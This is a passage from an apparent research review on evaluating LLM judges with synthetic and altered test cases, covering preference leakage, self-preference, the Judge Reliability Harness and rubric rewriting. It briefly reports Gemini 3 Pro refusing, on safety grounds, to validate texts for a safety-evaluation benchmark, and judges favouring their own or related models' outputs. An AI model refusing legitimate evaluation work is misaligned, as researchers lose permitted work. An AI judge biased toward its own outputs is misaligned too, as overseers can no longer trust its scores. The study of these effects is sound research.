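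Synthetic tests aren't always easier. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), 13 models averaged 0.827 for faithfulness on 27 natural cases of conflicting information and 0.684 on 282 synthetic ones. A team therefore can't correct a synthetic score by subtracting a standard amount.

### Finding faults and estimating performance

These studies all measure whether a test set ranks systems correctly or gives realistic scores. Someone refining a criterion first needs to know whether a case exposes a fault in it. A single case can do that even if it is rare among real texts, as when the editor saw from the calm, one-sided article that her definition of "Biased" had a gap.

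The case has to make sense, and she has to be able to decide how to label it. A generated article that contradicts itself may produce a disagreement without revealing anything about the criterion. She should also check any rewrite on ordinary texts, because a change that fixes a rare case can cause errors on common ones.

Generated cases that are too easy, as many of the synthetic questions were, will expose few faults. Asking for borderline cases is meant to prevent this, but it doesn't help with kinds of text that the generator never produces. Questions generated from the Warsaw faculty's pages, however many there were, would not have shown how its chatbot handled questions those pages couldn't answer. Agreement on every generated case is therefore weak evidence that a criterion has no faults.

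Cases chosen to find faults also distort estimates of how well the judge will do on real texts. They can make the worse draft of a criterion score higher. The invented figures below show how often a judge agrees with the editor with each of two drafts.

| | Clear texts | Borderline texts | Generated set, half borderline | Real articles, 2% borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft A | 97% | 55% | 76.0% | 96.2% |
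| Draft B | 92% | 75% | 83.5% | 91.7% |

Draft B scores 7.5 points higher than Draft A on the generated set but 4.5 points lower on real articles. The generated set is still useful because it shows that Draft A handles borderline texts badly. If those texts matter most to the editor, she may reasonably prefer Draft B, or she may try to combine the two.

She could correct the overall score by giving each type of text its proper weight. But she would need to know how many real articles are borderline, and whether the judge does equally well on real and generated texts of the same type. She can't check either without labelling some real articles.

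Choosing a judge model on synthetic cases is probably riskier than choosing between two drafts for the same judge. Van Elburg and colleagues found that rankings were least reliable when they changed the language model. The model that generates the cases could also add bias if it is related to one of the judges. None of these studies ranked judges or criteria, so this is only an analogy.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before launching a system, and a sample of that size would help test a judge too. If the judge agreed with the editor on 90 of 100 randomly chosen articles, the 95% confidence interval for their agreement rate would run from roughly 84% to 96%. But if 2% of real articles are borderline, the sample would contain only about two of them, so the editor would still need generated cases to test the judge on borderline articles.

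## Preference leakage: when the generator and the judge are related models

Synthetic text can also distort an evaluation when the model that wrote it is related to the judge. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that LLM judges often overrate models trained on such text. In their set-up, a generator writes example answers, a student model learns to imitate them, and a judge compares the student's answers with another model's. If the generator and the judge are the same model or closely related, the student may pick up traits that this judge prefers, such as a certain tone or layout, and score higher without writing better answers.

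The finding doesn't apply directly, because refining a criterion doesn't involve training a student model. But the same model may well both write the test cases and judge them, as Llama 3.3 did in the experiment with 24 practitioners, and that could hide faults in a criterion.

### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, which gave them three students, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three original models then judged pairs of students on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. These are the win rates for two of the Mistral students on AlpacaEval:

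| Judge | GPT-4o's student wins | Gemini's student wins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Each judge preferred its own student. The preference leakage score takes each student's win rate from its related judge and measures how far it exceeds the student's average from both judges, as a share of that average. It then averages the two results:

GPT-4o's student: average = (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95, excess = (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 ≈ 19.9%

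Gemini's student: average = (63.2 + 44.9) / 2 = 54.05, excess = (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 ≈ 16.9%

Score = (19.9% + 16.9%) / 2 = 18.4%

If the students are evenly matched and there are no ties, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here. The score shows that the judges disagree in the expected direction, but not which of them is wrong. An unbiased GPT-4o and a heavily biased Gemini could produce the same score as two moderately biased judges. To find out which judges were biased, three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students the most and Llama favoured its own the least.

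### What made leakage stronger or weaker

The scores below are averages over the two sets of questions. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later round.

| Generators and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
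| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair with Gemini had a high leakage score, but two of the three pairs without it scored close to zero. Leakage therefore depends heavily on the models. The exact figures also depend on the judge's instructions. Rewording the instructions raised one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

The other tests mostly used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, whose score was 23.6% when each generator was also a judge. The score fell to 8.9% when the judges were close relatives of the generators (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they were older relatives. The older judges were also weaker, so distance within the family may not explain the whole drop. Leakage also passed through an intermediate model, as the score was still 19% to 22% when a student learned from a model that had learned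 from the judge.

Leakage also depended on how the student learned. When the generators only picked the better of two existing answers for the student to learn from, the leakage score was 5.2%. When the student saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt, without training, the score was −2.7%. Mixing in other training data reduced leakage roughly in proportion, and leakage was lower for mathematical questions than for writing or programming.

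Style and layout seem to account for much of the effect. Rewriting the students' answers to remove their style but keep the content reduced one score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers when asked, so leakage apparently doesn't require this recognition.

A small test with newer models found no consistent leakage. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using up to 3,800 examples written by Claude. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the models' feedback on seven qualities. If Claude favours models trained on Claude's text, its scores should rise relative to GPT's as the training data grows. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's scores exceeded GPT's by a margin that grew from 0.059 to 0.168 for one trained model but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 for the other.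 None of the seven qualities showed the predicted rise for both models.

This is weak evidence against leakage. Even the smallest training set had 1,000 examples from Claude, so the test would miss any leakage that had already reached full strength at that size. A student trained on another model's answers would have been a better comparison.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote. It is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be better, or the judge may pick a wrong answer because it can't solve the problem. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for both. They took questions that a judge had answered badly and measured how likely it was to prefer its own answer to a better one. They then repeated the comparison with another model's bad answer in place of the judge's. They counted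 as self-preference only how much more likely the judge was to prefer the bad answer when it was its own.

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found by earlier methods remained, and it was uneven. Llama 3.3 70B, the model from the EvalAssist experiment, favoured its own wrong answers by 23 percentage points on general-knowledge questions but showed no excess preference for them on mathematics questions. Each result is based on fewer than 60 questions.

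Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that apply written criteria, which is closer to how people use EvalAssist. Some of the criteria were objective enough for a program to check. GPT-5 wrongly passed code that had failed a test about 20 times as often when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had. That ratio is large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall (97% of its verdicts were correct). On simple instructions such as "no commas", only two of 12 judges clearly favoured their own text.

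On medical conversations, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. But the two Llama judges were less lenient with their own answers than with other models' answers. The reference judgements came from a vote among five language models, not from doctors.

GPT-5's mistakes in judging its own code may not come from favouritism. A model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program will probably misunderstand it again when checking the program. These repeated errors are a concern for anyone refining a criterion, even if self-preference turns out to be rare.

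Judges can also favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families compare answers from all four, but no judge read its own answers. Answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from the others. The effect shrank by 61% when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge, so familiar wording may explain much of it. Human quality labels for some of the answers made no difference to the result.

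In another dataset, models shared a preference for model-written text that was much stronger than any preference for their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 choices between human-written and model-written descriptions. The five models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose their own text only 1.9 points more often than its general appeal would predict (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6). But all five preferred GPT-4's product descriptions to human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so he has a commercial interest in the question. The data included only one pair of related models and can't rule out the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found.

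### How a shared model could hide a misreading

The closest published evidence on using one model as both generator and judge comes from translation. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote test texts in languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, and then each translated all the texts into English. When an independent program scored the translations, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also scored the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places in the three-model ranking. The models' texts in these languages were repetitive, so the effect may be smaller in English.

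Shared mistakes may matter more than shared style. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions and answer keys the models had written themselves. The models' scores were inflated, and the researchers attributed 67% of the inflation in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to wrong answer keys. A model that made a mistake in the key tended to repeat it when taking the test.

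In EvalAssist, the user chooses the expected label, so a mistake shared by the generator and the judge doesn't automatically count as agreement. But users can correct only the cases they see, and a model that serves as both generator and judge may not write the cases that would reveal its mistakes as a judge.

Suppose a user at a hospital wants replies to patients to be "respectful", meaning that they don't talk down to people, but the model takes the word to mean "polite". When asked for test cases, the model writes courteous replies, rude ones and, for the borderline cases, slightly curt ones. It then judges them all by their politeness. The user agrees with every label, because rude replies are disrespectful on her reading too. She never sees a courteous reply that explains a diagnosis as if to a small child, which the judge would wrongly label respectful.

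The risk is greatest when the user and the model have different qualities in mind. If both mean politeness and the user is just stricter, their disagreement will show as soon as they judge the curt replies. A problem may also come to light by accident, when the model fails to write what it was asked for or gives a text a different verdict from the one it was written to receive.

In the 24-practitioner experiment, the judge agreed with participants slightly less often on generated cases than on manual ones, so there is no sign that using the same model as generator and judge made the cases too easy. But participants had asked for borderline cases, which should lower agreement, and the experiment had no second generator for comparison.

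The claim that a shared model hides misreadings is therefore inferred from how these tools work and from studies of other tasks. None of these studies tested it on criteria refinement.

### An experiment that would test it

Researchers could take four models from different families and use each as a generator with each of the four as a judge, which gives 16 combinations. People would refine a criterion with one combination and then test it, with the same judge, on real texts they had labelled themselves and kept out of refinement. The cost of sharing a model would be:

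Cost = average agreement with different models − average agreement with the same model

Four of the combinations use the same model as generator and judge, and the other 12 use two different models. Within both groups, every model appears equally often in each role, so a particularly good generator or judge wouldn't distort the result. Awuni and colleagues show why this balance matters. A simple comparison of how each judge treated its own family and the others made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared different judges on the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias.

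The full experiment would need roughly 330 refinement sessions to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop, if scores varied between people by about 14 points, as they did with EvalAssist.

A smaller first step would be to have each model write cases for the same criteria, have people label the cases once, and run all four judges on them. If each judge disagreed with people less often on the cases its own model wrote than we would expect from the other judges' results, the first part of the argument would be right. The full experiment would still be needed to show whether this leads to worse criteria.

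### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to generate the cases with a model from a different family than the judge. A different model from the same company may not be enough, given the family effects. *CoEval* (2026) describes a similar rule for ranking models, under which no judge scores a model from its own vendor. But models from different families can still share a misreading. They are trained on much of the same web text, as *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) points out for Llama 3 and Yi 1.5, and Żatuchin's results suggest that they also have similar preferences. A model from another family may also be worse at writing cases.

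Using several generators makes it more likely that one of them uses "respectful" the way the hospital does. Yuan and colleagues combined tests from several models, had the models reword one another's questions and correct the answer keys, and gave more weight to the less biased tests. The average correlation with human-made tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Much of that gain may have come from better answer keys, which the user already provides in refinement. Several generators also produce more text for her to read, and they may still not produce the case she needs.

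Expected labels chosen by a person keep the judge's own reading from becoming the standard, especially if the user chooses each label before she sees the judge's answer. They can also help correct a biased judge. Li and colleagues measured how much more often a judge wrongly sided with a related model than against it. Adjusting the judge's verdicts with a separate set of labelled examples reduced this difference from 17.8 to 7.3, whereas with an instruction to be impartial it was 18.3. But labels can't reveal a misreading that affects none of the labelled texts.

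Real examples address that gap most directly. If the hospital gave the generator a few real replies that patients had complained about, some would probably be condescending, and the generator could vary them. Rewording real text with a model seems to add little bias. In the study by Yuan and colleagues, it accounted for 15% of the inflation in mathematics and 9% in language understanding. Getting enough real examples is difficult, though. A user with only a handful must either give them to the generator or keep them for the final test, because variations on a held-out text would make that test too easy.

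## The Judge Reliability Harness: checking judges with altered responses

Another advantage of altering an existing text instead of writing a new one is that the correct verdict may follow from the change. If an essay deserves 4 points out of 6, it still deserves 4 after someone adds blank lines between its paragraphs. The Judge Reliability Harness, open-source software that the nonprofit research institution RAND released in early 2026, uses such changes to test LLM judges. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tried it on four judges in *Judge Reliability Harness* and found that none was reliable on every task.

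EvalAssist's inline edits change texts in similar ways, but the user picks the expected label. The harness keeps or reverses a label that the text already has, so it can run many tests without asking anyone for new labels. This only works if the original label is right. According to RAND's *User Guide*, a model can supply the labels if a dataset has none, but then that model's mistakes carry over to the labels of the altered texts.

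### What each test changes

The main tests, which RAND's *Reliability Tests* describes in more detail, are as follows.

| Test | Change to the response | What a reliable judge should do |
|---|---|---|
| Label flip | It now contradicts the original or clearly breaks the rubric, but keeps its topic and structure | Reverse its verdict |
| Format (three tests) | Extra blank lines, extra spaces within lines, or indentation | Keep its verdict |
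| Paraphrase | New wording and sentence structure, same meaning | Keep its verdict |
| Length (two tests) | A longer or shorter version with the same facts | Keep its verdict |
| Repeated runs | None | Give the same verdict each time |
| Score levels | A new response for each level of the scale | Give the intended score |

The label flip is needed because a judge that gave every text the same verdict would look perfectly stable under the format, paraphrase and length changes. RAND also lists an "answer ambiguity" test, which only shows the judge the same text several times and doesn't produce borderline cases.

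Two further tests alter transcripts, which record the steps an AI agent took on a task. The first edits a transcript so that it violates the rubric, and the second keeps or edits a transcript so that it complies. One model plans which of the agent's messages to change, and another rewrites them one at a time, using a running summary to keep the transcript coherent. An optional verifier model checks the result.

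### Writing a response for every score

The score-level test is the closest to EvalAssist's generator because it writes new responses instead of altering old ones. It is meant for scales such as 1 to 6, where real responses often cluster around a few scores. The software tracks which scores still need responses.

For example, to fill the bucket for a score of 2, the generating model receives the rubric and one or more real responses that scored 2. It writes a new response, and a second model, the validator, scores it. If the validator also gives it a 2, the response goes into the bucket. Otherwise, the software raises the generating model's temperature and tries again until it reaches a limit. In RAND's example settings for student essays, the temperature starts at 1.0 and can rise only to 1.1, and the software stops after two failures in a row.

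A similarity check can remove responses that copy the originals. The software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content and compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction. The example settings put the cut-off at 0.9 but leave the check off. As RAND describes it, the check compares new responses with the originals, so it wouldn't stop the generator from repeating itself.

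The validator's score is only another model's judgement, and filtering by it favours easy cases, as does any filter that drops disputed ones. In the example settings, GPT-4o mini writes, validates and judges the essays, although using the same model for all three steps can hide mistakes. Dev and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the validator in their experiments.

### Results from four judges

Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges, all since overtaken by newer models, on small samples from four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains school students' essays, scored from 1 to 6. The other three use yes-or-no verdicts. FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens public safety, HarmBench harmful content, and AgentHarm harmful tasks for AI agents. On AgentHarm, they replaced Sonnet, whose scores often contradicted its written reasoning, with the newer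 Claude Opus 4.5.

The table shows how often verdicts matched the expected label on the first three benchmarks, averaged over the four judges.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs, text unaltered | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Extra blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
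| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | not listed | 72.5% |
| Label flip | not run | 63.3% | 50.0% |
| Score levels | 68.0% | not run | not run |

Llama 4 Maverick, by far the cheapest judge, was best or nearly best on all four benchmarks, but its scores on individual tests ranged from 30% to 100%. On AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the 16 violations the harness had introduced, while Gemini wrongly flagged four of the 16 compliant transcripts.

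Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disrupt judges more than changes in wording. That holds for HarmBench, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing disrupted judges more than any of the format changes did. The essay results are harder to interpret because the scores measure agreement with the expected label, not whether the judge's grade changed. A judge that disagrees with the human grade on the original essay will usually be marked wrong on the reformatted one too, even if the formatting has no effect on its grade.

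The repeated runs leave the text unchanged, so they give a rough baseline. The paper describes them as comparing a judge's scores with one another, but it also reports how far those scores were from the expected ones, so the percentages appear to measure agreement with the expected label here too. If so, the judges matched the human grade on only 37.5% of unaltered essays, and the three format tests, which average 42.5%, show no harm from formatting. The average error was 0.8 points on unaltered essays, 1.3 with extra blank lines, and 0.5 with extra spaces. Counting how often each judge's own score changed would measure the effect of formatting directly.

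Agreement was lower on the essays partly because a judge had to pick the right score out of six instead of choosing between two answers. The judges did best on the essays that a model had written for each score level, perhaps because the validator had removed essays whose scores were in doubt.

Most of these percentages rest on ten samples per judge, so one verdict moves a score by ten points. Six correct verdicts out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 83%. Testing two judges on the same ten texts allows a more precise comparison, but one judge would still have to be right on six texts that the other got wrong, with no reversals, to make chance an unlikely explanation (2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03). The HarmBench sample was apparently larger than the ten texts stated in the paper, since scores such as 53.33% and 93.33% fit 15 texts. The score-level test seems to have used about 31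 essays. Averaging over the four judges doesn't make up for having few texts, because an unusual essay affects all four.

### How much human review the cases needed

The harness lets a person accept, edit or reject each altered response before the judges see it. Dev and colleagues report that the cases from PERSUADE, HarmBench and FORTRESS needed no edits. Reviewers changed one or more messages in 14 of 16 agent transcripts when the aim was to introduce a violation, but in only two of 16 when the aim was a compliant transcript. Dev and colleagues attribute the edits mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, which altered the transcripts and apparently tended to avoid writing harmful steps.

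A reviewer can check a paraphrase of a short answer by comparing two passages, but reviewing a transcript means following a sequence of actions, deciding whether the violation is real, and repairing it without contradicting later messages. If seven in eight transcripts need this, the generator saves much less work than one would expect from the number of cases. The researchers kept their samples small partly to keep review manageable, but they don't report how long it took.

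The three benchmarks that needed no edits may still contain wrong labels. On FORTRESS, the judges agreed with the flipped label only half the time, no better than guessing. They may have been poor at spotting the reversals, or GPT-4o mini may have softened responses it was supposed to make dangerous. When Gemini 3 Pro refused to validate a text on safety grounds, GPT-4o mini validated its own output instead. A reviewer who sees the intended label next to a plausible text may accept the label too readily, so labelling a sample without seeing the intended labels would be a stronger check.

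RAND also lets users turn off the review, and the software then accepts every case that reaches this stage. That may be reasonable for blank lines, which can hardly change a label, but it is much riskier for label flips.

### Reversed answers with unreversed verdicts

The quality of the altered texts matters even more in a larger experiment, in which a judge often did not react when an answer was reversed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. They first trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the criteria alone, without the answers. The classifier scored between 0.80 and 0.88 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5.

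This could mean that the judge reacts to the wording of a criterion instead of the answer, but it could also be because some criteria are harder to meet. For example, most answers from a small model will fail a criterion that asks for an exact drug dose, so a classifier can predict the verdict from the criterion even if the judge makes no mistakes.

To separate these explanations, Bagaria and colleagues kept the conversation and the criterion fixed and changed only the answer. Mistral 7B, a small model, wrote one answer to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5 7B judged each separately. The 493 usable pairs had these outcomes:

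| Verdicts on the two answers | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both as intended | 186 | 37.7% |
| Both the opposite of what was intended | 88 | 17.8% |
| Both "satisfied" | 107 | 21.7% |
| Both "violated" | 112 | 22.7% |

The judge got both answers right in 37.7% of pairs, a poor result given that tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in 25%. Scoring by pairs is strict, because one mistake makes the whole pair count as wrong. Of the 986 individual verdicts, 591 (60%) were as intended.

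Some of the failures must be due to faulty pairs. A small model may not know enough medicine to satisfy a clinician's criterion, in which case "violated" is the right verdict on both answers. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand and acknowledge that construction errors may have contributed, but they don't report an error rate. If a share f of the pairs was faulty, and none of those happened to produce the intended verdicts, then

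success rate on sound pairs = 37.7% / (1 − f).

If 30% of the pairs were faulty, the judge would have succeeded on 54% of the sound ones. For that figure to reach 90%, 58% of all pairs would have to be faulty, which is hard to believe if the inspection was at all careful. Faulty pairs could explain many of the failures, but probably not most. Clinicians could narrow the estimated share of faulty pairs by labelling 100 randomly chosen pairs without knowing which answer was meant to pass.

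An automatic validator would be a weak substitute for human review. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) studied texts rewritten to change their label. Even the best validator model differed from human readers by 22.78% on average in how often it found that the label had changed. The paper concludes that an automated process like this needs human oversight.

A second HealthBench test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in only 16.8% of cases for answers from Gemma and 32.2% for answers from Llama. In most of the other cases, the judge found that the answer failed both versions, which can be correct. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "gives the correct dose" and "gives an incorrect dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked that each criterion's meaning had been reversed, but that doesn't guarantee that every answer satisfies one version or the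 other.

### Training small judges on the same kind of pairs

Pairs of responses with opposite labels can also serve as training data. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) started with responses that already had a label for one of six yes-or-no criteria. For each response, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a counterfactual, a response to the same question that should get the opposite label. DeepSeek-R1 then compared the two in both orders. The researchers kept a pair for training only if both comparisons agreed with the intended labels, and they dropped the item after repeated failures.

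Qwen3 8B trained on both the original labelled responses and the pairs averaged 90.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 87.9 when trained on the original responses alone. The best commercial model scored 78.6, but it was not trained on this data and so had no chance to learn each dataset's labelling criteria.

Pairing two responses that differ only in the quality being judged is meant to show the model where the dividing line is. But the paper's example pair differs in much more than that. It contrasts a short text about pickpocketing, which reads like the rules of a game, with a formal refusal that offers safety advice. A model could learn from this pair simply that refusals are acceptable. The experiment also doesn't test adding the new responses as ordinary labelled examples, so the gain may come from the extra text rather than the pairing.

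Based on the number of training examples, about 9% of the original responses never led to an acceptable pair. The share was 1% for whether a text reads as AI-written and 15% for factual correctness. Zangooei and colleagues suggest focusing future generation on responses near the dividing line, where a judge has most to learn, but their filter would probably reject many of the resulting pairs.

### Eight kinds of difficult case

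*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes an open-source tool for grading with rubrics, gives the most detailed list of difficult cases. Its test set has 100 chatbot conversations written by a language model and labelled on six criteria, such as factual accuracy and helpfulness. Up to 20 of them are deliberately ambiguous or hard to judge. The paper sorts these into eight kinds, and the last column of the table below adds the decision that each kind leaves to the user.

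| Kind of case | Example | What the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between criteria | A factually wrong answer in fluent prose | Nothing, if each criterion has its own score |
| Borderline fact | A mostly correct answer with one subtle error | How much inaccuracy is acceptable |
| Borderline length | Three sentences on a fairly complex question | How much detail the question needs |
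| Doubtful relevance of a criterion | A partly philosophical question, graded on how specific the advice is | Whether the criterion applies |
| Wrong context | Legal advice that is correct in another country | Whether "accurate" means accurate for this reader |
| Polite refusal | A sensible safety warning that leaves the question unanswered | Whether a justified refusal can be helpful |
| Satisfaction against helpfulness | A correct answer that leaves the reader dissatisfied | Whether the two criteria measure different things |
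| Simplification | An accessible explanation that may mislead | How much precision can be lost |

Only some of these are borderline, meaning that they partly fit two answer options. A three-sentence answer may fall between "Too brief" and "Just right", but the fluent but wrong answer is clearly well written and clearly inaccurate. It tests whether the judge assesses accuracy separately from writing quality. The list can help users of a generator like EvalAssist's, because asking for "correct advice for the wrong country" is more precise than asking for a borderline case.

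The labels on the ambiguous conversations are less useful. They date from when the model wrote the texts. A second, independent round of labelling covered half the set, without access to the first labels. Kappa between the two rounds was 0.87 for naturalness but 0.62 for factual accuracy and 0.51 for length. The disagreements over accuracy typically involved borderline cases, such as whether an omission counts as an error. This half included only eight of the ambiguous conversations, too few to show how reliable their labels are.

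Gemini 3 Flash, acting as the judge, rated 27 of the 28 responses labelled "somewhat satisfied" as "very satisfied", and none as "somewhat satisfied". It probably avoids middle options, since the same happened with other criteria. But for any single response, we can't tell from the data whether the judge or the reference label is wrong.

### Why a borderline case needs a person's label

In a clear case, the harness's test is valid as long as the original label is right and the alteration did what it was supposed to do. People can check both. A borderline case may have no right label. If an article partly fits both "Biased" and "Non-biased", there is no opposite label for a flip to produce. Even a paraphrase is a doubtful test, because changing one word could change which label is correct, and a changed verdict would then be right.

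Adding validators doesn't help, because their agreement shows how models usually interpret the criterion, which may not be what this user means by it. When validators disagree, the software either discards the case or uses the majority verdict.

Several people may not produce a single right answer either. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish the answers a person considers reasonable from the one they pick when they may choose only one. Leaving careless mistakes aside, for a yes-or-no question:

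share choosing "Yes" = share who accept only "Yes" + (share who accept both × how often they then choose "Yes")

Suppose 10% of readers accept only "Yes", 40% accept only "No" and 50% accept both. If those who accept both choose "Yes" a fifth of the time, 20% of all readers answer "Yes". If they choose it four fifths of the time, 50% do. The readers' views of the text are the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of how those who accept both answers choose between them.

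A judge can therefore agree less with human raters just because it resolves the ambiguity differently. Guerdan and colleagues ran an experiment on toxic comments with five commercial models. The judge that looked best by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen when they took ambiguity into account. They suggest letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "Maybe" option. Either would suit a test of an existing judge, but someone refining a criterion still has to decide which label ambiguous texts should get.

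Altered copies become useful again once the editor has decided on a label. Suppose she labels a one-sided report "Biased" because it gives one party the last word. Copies that differ only in spacing can keep her label, and so can paraphrases if she rereads them. She can also ask for one version with a more balanced ending and another with a more slanted one. If the judge's verdict changes at the same point as hers, the criterion probably describes well where she draws the line, at least for reports like this one.

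## Rewriting rubrics with and without human labels

When the editor decides that a one-sided report deserves "Biased", she settles a question that the wording of her criterion left open. Such decisions take time, and several research teams have tried to improve rubrics without human labels. Some of their methods made judges agree more with one another, and others produced criteria that better separated good answers from bad ones. Agreement with people improved less, and it did not detectably improve in the experiment with the closest control.

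### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

If several judges apply the same rubric clause differently, the clause may be unclear, and a clearer version might help. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They committed their hypotheses and tests to version-controlled files before the evaluation, though not to an outside registry.

Claude Opus 5.5 first split each rubric into separate clauses. Five judges, three from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI and Google, then applied every clause to a fifth of the texts. For each clause, the researchers calculated how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts. Opus rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to five per rubric and never more than half of a rubric's clauses. The researchers gave it the texts the judges had disagreed on and the judges' reasons, but no human ratings. Where possible, Opus also added examples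 that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

The judges then scored the remaining texts with the old and new rubrics. As a control, Opus rewrote an equal number of the other clauses in the same way. The texts came from SummEval (news summaries rated by experts), HealthBench (the medical conversations described earlier) and USR (chatbot replies rated by three people each). The table shows the nine planned comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

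| | SummEval | HealthBench | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among judges, compared with the original rubric | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) |
| Agreement with people, compared with the original rubric | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |
| Agreement among judges, compared with rewriting other clauses | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

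Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges throughout. Agreement with people is measured on SummEval with Kendall's tau, on USR with Spearman's correlation, and on HealthBench with an accuracy score that weights both verdicts equally, so the figures in that row aren't comparable with one another.

On SummEval, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting other clauses had almost no effect, so it mattered which clauses Opus rewrote. But the judges' agreement with the experts did not improve, and the interval makes a gain of more than about 0.02 unlikely.

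On the other two datasets, agreement among judges never changed by as much as 0.05, the smallest effect the researchers had decided to count. The fall in agreement with physicians on HealthBench wasn't significant after correcting for nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test of the method, because Opus rewrote only five of its 34 criteria. Those five applied to 15% of the test cases, and Opus found no suitable examples for any of them. On USR, the judges already agreed well on several qualities, which left less room for improvement.

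The SummEval comparison also combines two changes, splitting the rubric into a list of clauses and rewriting the disputed ones. Splitting lowered tau with the experts from 0.501 to 0.480, and rewriting the disputed clauses raised it to 0.494, so the rewriting itself may have helped slightly. But the control, which rewrote the other clauses instead, reached 0.516 and agreed with people more on all three datasets. Although those differences were small enough to be due to chance, they give no reason to think that disputed clauses are the best ones to rewrite.

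### How judges can converge on the wrong reading

Suppose the editor's rubric asks whether an article covers both sides fairly, and by "fairly" she means with equal prominence. Three of the five judges compare how much space each side gets, and two compare prominence. On articles where the two readings lead to different verdicts, four of the ten pairs of judges agree with each other, and judges agree with the editor 40% of the time on average.

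A rewrite that mentions only space would make all five judges agree on an answer that is wrong by her standard, whereas mentioning prominence would make them all right. The rewriting model has no information about which she means. If it picked her reading for 40% of such clauses, agreement among the judges would rise from 40% to 100% on these articles, but their average agreement with her would stay at 40%.

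Han and Kim suggest that something like this happened on SummEval. The rewriting model may have made it worse, since it came from the same company as three of the judges and may have produced wordings that those three interpret similarly.

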